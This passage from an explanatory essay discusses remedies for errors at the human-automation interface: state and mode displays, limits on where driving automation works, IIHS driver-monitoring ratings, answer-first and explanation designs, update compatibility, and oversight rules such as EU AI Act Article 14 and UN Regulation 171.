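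Faster decision support can also improve safety. A collision warning that is right slightly less often than a careful driver is still useful if it comes a second earlier. However, a short experiment may miss drawbacks that appear later. Vaccaro and colleagues' estimates do not cover learning, lasting skill or the performance of whole organisations.

MASAI shows how to make such a trade openly. Before seeing the results, the researchers decided to accept AI-supported screening as no worse only if the data ruled out a 20 percent rise in interval cancers. The upper end of the plausible range was 18 percent, so the trial narrowly passed. Because the limit is public, anyone who thinks a 20 percent rise is too much to risk for less reading can object. According to Sánchez, an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women also compared false alarms. In both groups, 1.5 percent of women were called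 back and turned out not to have cancer.

No comparable limit exists for partial driving automation. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, calls it a convenience feature "like power windows or heated seats". Convenience can justify a small risk that drivers accept for themselves, but it is a weaker reason for exposing pedestrians and other drivers to new errors, since they don't benefit from it.

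## What reduces these errors?

Some remedies show operators what the machine is doing. A driver who uses partial automation only for convenience still needs to know when it has stopped steering. Other remedies give the machine better information about its operator, or change how people use advice that may be wrong. A remedy for one kind of error may do nothing for another. For example, explaining a recommendation would not have told the *John S. McCain*'s crew which station controlled the steering.

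### Showing the machine's actual state

A display should show what the machine is actually doing rather than the command it was given. At Three Mile Island, that would have required a sensor on the valve itself, whose reading could have contradicted the operators' belief that the valve was closed.

Displays also need to make the current mode clear. Airbus changed its vertical speed display from "-33" to "-3300", which let pilots tell a vertical speed from an angle without remembering which one they had selected. Displays should show the age of data too. On the *Royal Majesty*, a position calculated by dead reckoning looked much like a satellite fix, and a line reading "last satellite fix 30 hours ago" would have been hard to misinterpret. A date beside the entry for the school in Minab could have helped planners see which records most needed rechecking, though it would not have revealed that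 the building had become a school.

Some cars still don't show when their automation has switched off, so the driver could go on believing that the car was steering. IIHS tested 14 partial automation systems, and its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) describes two, from Nissan and BMW, that switched off without an alert when a key safety feature was disengaged. Volvo's did so when the driver unbuckled the seat belt.

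The evidence for better displays comes mostly from accident investigations and from formal checks such as Rushby's, in which a reliable mode light removed the surprises as long as the pilot looked at it. There is much less evidence of how many accidents such displays prevent. The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, a British professional body, reviewed the Mountain View crash in *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles* and found little evidence that guidance through a car's interface worked for any manufacturer.

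The main drawback of adding indicators is that each one competes with the others for attention. The crew at Three Mile Island already had more than 100 alarms, and some of the pilots Sarter and Woods studied took minutes to notice that an indicator had disappeared. An important change therefore needs its own signal, but designers can use only a few such signals before people start ignoring them.

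### Limiting where the system works

Designers can state in a manual where drivers should use a system, or they can program the system not to switch on anywhere else. The second method works even if the driver has not read the manual or does not remember it. A rule that blocked Autosteer on roads with cross traffic would have kept it off at Williston, whatever the driver thought "highway" meant.

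The case for such limits is based on crashes like that one, where the system was plainly outside the conditions it was designed for. Nobody seems to have published a good comparison of crash rates with and without them. Drivers lose the feature on roads where most trips would have gone well, and the car has to hand back control at the boundary, which creates another point where the driver could be confused.

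A car can look up the road type on a map, but fog and glare are harder to assess. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) suggest warning operators when the system nears the edge of its design domain, or designing it to cope with somewhat worse conditions than it should meet. They acknowledge that a system may have difficulty detecting that edge, and that validating a design domain is still an open research problem.

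### Watching the driver's eyes

A steering-wheel torque sensor provides some information about the driver's hands. A camera can also track where the driver's head or eyes are pointing, which is a closer measure of attention, but it cannot detect whether a driver facing the road is thinking about it.

IIHS tested driver monitoring by covering the camera lens, obscuring the driver's face, and having the driver look down or take both hands off the wheel. In cars that allow hands-free driving, the driver also held a foam block about the size of a phone. IIHS combined these results with tests of warnings, emergency responses and other features, and rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

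| Area tested | Main requirements | Systems meeting all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Detect a covered camera or face, eyes off the road, and hands that are absent or occupied | 0 of 14 |
| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds; a third kind, or slowing down, before 20 seconds | 4 of 14 |
| Emergency procedures | Slow down within 35 seconds, call for help, and block the system for the rest of the drive | 1 of 14 |
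| Safety features | Work only with seat belts, emergency braking and lane departure prevention in use | 3 of 14 |

Lexus's Teammate was the acceptable system. When the test driver looked away with the foam block in both hands, it gave audible and visual alerts after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Seven systems did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds.

A camera alone did not guarantee a good result. Ford's two systems came closest to meeting the monitoring requirements but were rated poor overall, partly because drivers could use them without other safety features. General Motors' Super Cruise had the best emergency procedures but poor driver monitoring. IIHS's president said the fixes were readily available because at least one system had performed well in each category.

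These ratings are now dated, so they do not show how well the newest cars monitor their drivers. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* listed the same 14 systems in January 2026, with Teammate still the only one rated acceptable. The cars were from model years 2021 to 2024, and Tesla's software predated its December 2023 recall. The published requirements for a good rating also leave out road type, so a system could meet them all and still steer on a highway with cross traffic.

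Even a prompt alert can come too late. The truck at Williston should have been visible for at least seven seconds, so a driver who looked down just as it came into view could have hit it before receiving an alert that met the ten-second limit. Lexus's four-second alert would have left that driver about three seconds to react. Camera monitoring is better suited to ending the long lapses in attention that Autopilot allowed than to preventing a crash when a driver glances away just as a hazard appears.

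The effect of monitoring on behaviour over months of driving is also unclear. When CIEHF wrote, it had found no published evidence that either torque or camera systems kept drivers watching the road in ordinary use. It expected that some drivers would fool the sensors and that alarms would lose their urgency as they became familiar. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* mentions two later studies in which monitoring and reminders did not always keep drivers engaged.

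The same page also describes cooperative steering, which lets the driver make small adjustments within the lane without switching the automation off, so the two share the steering. Drivers whose cars allowed this were 40 to 48 percent less likely than others to say they would stay hands-free when the traffic or the road became stressful. Survey answers may not match behavior, and careful drivers may choose different cars. Still, the change is cheap, and 11 of the 14 rated systems, all but Super Cruise and Tesla's two, already had a good score for it.

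Publishing ratings may improve designs. IIHS (2025) reports that 16 percent of the 2022 models it evaluated earned a good rating for seat belt reminders, compared with nearly three-quarters of 2025 models. The institute plans to add driver attention systems and other features to the criteria for its top safety award by 2030.

### Asking for the person's answer first

Seeing a machine's advice first can anchor a person's judgement. An organisation can prevent this by making people record their own answer before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design and two others, one that made people wait for the advice and one that showed it only on request. As a group, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's recommendation and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.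 The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped other people.

Xu's study of skin disease also suggests that it helps to have people answer before they see the AI's answer, since both doctors and laypeople deferred more when the AI's came first. This takes extra time on every case, including the many in which the AI is right. People may also become attached to their own first answer and reject good advice.

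The formula for the value of advice shows when the trade is worthwhile. Take again a person who is right 90 percent of the time and a machine that is right 85 percent of the time. Suppose that right advice corrects 60 percent of the person's errors and wrong advice spoils 50 percent of their correct answers, which lowers accuracy to 88.35 percent. If answering first cuts these shares to 50 and 30 percent, accuracy becomes

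90 + 100 × (0.10 × 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.90 × 0.15 × 0.3) ≈ 90.2 percent

The person now ignores more good advice but still does better, because they also reject more bad advice. These shares are invented, and with a much better machine the same change could do harm.

### Showing confidence

People can use a machine's confidence figure to decide which answers to check. This helps only if the figure matches the machine's real accuracy and people can do something useful with a doubtful answer.

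Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested confidence scores in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020). The scores helped people match their trust to the AI's reliability, but this was not enough to improve their decisions. The researchers suggested that people also need knowledge the AI lacks. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that chatbots' statements of uncertainty helped readers judge the chatbots' answers but did not improve the readers' own answers. Confidence scores are easy to display, and are most useful where a doubtful case can go to a specialist or a second test.

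### When explanations help

Explanations are supposed to let people check a machine's reasoning and reject it when it is bad, but they can also simply make the machine more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the pair more accurate than the recommendation alone did. Giving Rismani's participants a fuller account of a writing assistant also tended to make them accept more of its flawed suggestions.

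Concept bottleneck models offer an explanation that people can test. Such a model first predicts which of several features that people understand are present, then calculates its answer from only those features. A bird classifier might detect a striped chest and a white throat. If it misses the stripes, the user can mark them as present and see whether the predicted species changes.

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 705 people in total. Participants judged either whether emails were fraudulent or which of two sparrow species a bird belonged to. Some worked alone, while others saw a model's answer by itself, with six features, or with six features they could change. Each person judged ten items, chosen so that the model was right on eight, and received no feedback.

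| People's accuracy | No help | Answer only | Answer and fixed features | Answer and changeable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Sparrows, when the model was right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |

For emails, all three kinds of help improved on no help, but they did not differ significantly from one another overall. When the model was wrong, people who saw the fixed features were 68 percent accurate, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only its answer. For sparrows, only the people who could see the features did significantly better than those working alone.

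The sparrow results are less reassuring where the model was wrong. Estimates derived from the averages suggest that people were right on roughly 69 percent of these cases without help, 55 percent with only the model's answer, 50 percent with fixed features and 60 percent with changeable ones. The differences were not statistically significant, and rounding could move each estimate by several points. Merely displaying the features had protected people from the model's errors with emails, but these estimates give no sign that it did so with sparrows.

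Being able to change the features seems to have helped the people who did so. About a third of participants with this option never used it. When the researchers excluded them from the analysis of the sparrow experiment, accuracy rose to 86 percent, significantly above the 79 percent for people who saw only the answer. The remaining participants may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since excluding the same kind of participant made no such difference for emails.

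People changed a feature far more often when the model had misidentified it. For sparrows, they changed 33 percent of misidentified features, compared with 5 percent of correct ones. Stripes on a sparrow's chest are easy to check, but whether an email creates "time pressure" is more a matter of opinion, which may be why changing features did not improve accuracy for emails.

These models take more work to build, because somebody has to label the features as well as the final answers. The bird model's feature detector used 28,470 such labels. A diagnosis with many possible answers would need more than six features, and busy doctors might not have time to inspect them. The experiments support explanations that users can change for hard tasks with visible features, but not for every kind of advice.

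### Telling people where the system is weak

People know when to look harder if they get a specific warning, such as "this system often misses small tumours in dense tissue". Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested such descriptions in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). Their 225 participants identified fake reviews or classified satellite images or birds. The descriptions could improve participants' accuracy by helping them spot the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it performed well.

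Telling users where the software performs poorly is among the more promising remedies because it can correct both too much trust and too little. However, developers have to find the weak areas first, and users have to recognise when a case falls into one. The description also goes out of date when the software changes.

### When a more accurate update makes the team worse

Users who learn where a system fails can work around those failures. An update may then remove some old errors and add new ones where users have learned to trust the system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that a team can do worse after such an update even though the AI is more accurate.

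In a hypothetical example, a hospital has 1,000 scans, 200 of them from an old scanner. Its software is right on all 800 scans from newer machines and wrong on all 200 from the old one. The radiologist has noticed this, so she accepts the software's answers for scans from the newer machines and judges those from the old scanner herself. She gets 180 of those right, so together they are right on 980.

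The updated software is right on 850 scans, up from 800, but it now makes 100 errors on the newer scans and 50 on the old ones. If the radiologist keeps her habits, she gets 700 of the newer scans and 180 of the old ones right. The team's accuracy then falls from 98 to 88 percent, even though the software's has risen from 80 to 85 percent.

Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as

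cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

The compatibility score here is 700 ÷ 800, or 87.5 percent. A score of 100 percent would mean that the update introduced no new errors. The researchers found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates in models for predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. They proposed a training method that penalises new errors more heavily, which lets a developer trade some accuracy for compatibility.

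Keeping a new version of a system similar to the old one is sometimes worthwhile. But if the new version is much better and users can easily relearn its weaknesses, keeping it similar would preserve errors just because users are used to them. Either way, a developer who reports only the rise in overall accuracy leaves out where the new errors are, which is what users most need to know.

### Tracing a failure before anyone uses the system

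An assessor can look for some of these problems while the system is still being designed. Larwood and colleagues draw the work of the person and the machine as two linked cycles of observing the situation, making sense of it, deciding and acting. The assessor marks every point where information passes between the person and the machine, asks how the transfer could go wrong, and traces the causes and effects of each possible failure.

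Their example is an imaginary airport where an AI system recommends a landing order for aircraft. It draws on a real incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, an aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing. The controller and the AI each work out where to fit it in, and the controller then decides whether to use the AI's sequence.

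Suppose that the controller cannot understand the recommended sequence. The assessor traces this failure in both directions:

- **Causes.** The unusual traffic may be at the edge of what the system was designed for. Or small changes in the data, such as an aircraft slowing slightly, may make the sequence change repeatedly.
- **Immediate effect.** The controller spends time trying to understand the recommendation while the aircraft waits, so the advice brings no benefit.
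- **Later effects.** After several such episodes, the controller may ignore the system even when it is right. Or the controller may accept sequences without understanding them.

Each cause and effect needs its own remedy. The software could warn controllers when traffic approaches the limits of what it was designed to handle. To stop the displayed sequence from flickering, the software could replace it only when a new one is better by a set margin, although the displayed sequence will then sometimes be slightly worse than the best one available. The airport could train controllers and watch for unusual patterns in what they accept, such as a controller who suddenly accepts everything.

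Tracing the later effects is the most useful part of the method. A conventional test might record that the controller rejected a confusing recommendation and landed the aircraft safely, but it would miss what the controller learned from the experience.

This analysis finds only the failures that the assessor thinks to ask about, whereas model checking explores every state of a simplified system. Larwood and colleagues supply prompts, including whether the output is accurate and stable and whether the system reports its uncertainty. They illustrate the method with one invented case and do not test whether assessors who use it find more problems than those who don't. However, the method costs little compared with redesigning a finished system, and it can cover AI too complicated to describe as a short list of modes.

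### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act addresses interface errors more directly than most laws. Its rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. For some remote biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

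These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers would use to comply were late. Stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review. Medical devices and other regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The Act exempts military systems and leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own safety laws, so Article 14 would not have governed most of the accidents described here.

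The same regulation weakened a related duty on organisations, which previously had to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI and now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. This probably matters less than it seems, because physicians in Qazi's trial followed flawed advice even after 20 hours of training, so awareness alone is unlikely to be enough. Article 14's requirements for an interface that people can interpret and override are more promising.

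American rules on medical software rely on explanation. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on clinical decision support, saying it would not enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A single recommendation is quicker to use but gives doctors fewer alternatives to compare. The rules also depend on doctors reviewing the reasoning when they can, but about a third of Bogani's participants never changed any of the features they could adjust.

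UN Regulation No. 171 covers "driver control assistance systems", which include Level 2 automation in cars. It took effect in September 2024 in countries that apply UN vehicle rules. Cars must monitor the driver's eyes as well as hands, and give increasingly urgent warnings if the driver is not engaged. Manufacturers must not mislead customers about what the system can do. These requirements address both weaknesses that the NTSB found at Williston, where the car monitored the driver's engagement poorly and the driver overestimated the system's abilities. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, so IIHS has to rely on publicity to get similar safeguards adopted there.

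### Does a required reviewer have real control?

Critics argue that a rule requiring human review can make a bad system look safe. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, wrote in Military Times that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure". His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often stopped with an unexplained error message, and operators pressed P to continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day. By the time its software malfunctioned dangerously, pressing P had become routine. Six patients received overdoses, and three died.

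*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people supervise a more accurate system less well because they trust it more, and that the Act's Article 14 does not address this problem. Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

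The reviewer may also take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for a system they barely control, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She could have watched the road, but she could not change the one-second delay, the missing alert or the long solitary shifts, all of which Uber had chosen.

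The best argument for human review is that people do catch errors. In Bogani's email experiment, people who saw only the model's answer were still right on 55 percent of the emails it got wrong. Officials who looked closely at the false report on the Chinese cargo ship stopped the boarding. A reviewer can also use facts missing from the data and hear objections from the person affected.

That reply supports some reviewers more than others. The same people in the email experiment also overruled correct answers, so they scored 81 percent overall, barely above the model's 80. The officials who stopped the boarding had asked where the report came from, which isn't possible for someone who can only click "approve". Reviewers have real control if they have time to check, information that did not come from the machine, and the authority to say no without being punished for the delay. The critics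 are right about rules that require only a signature, because those rules provide none of these things.

Organisations can measure how often their reviewers catch an AI's errors. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tells screeners whether they caught them. A hospital or bank could plant known errors among an AI's recommendations and count how many its reviewers reject. This takes some of the reviewers' time, and the organisation must make sure that no planted error reaches a patient or customer.
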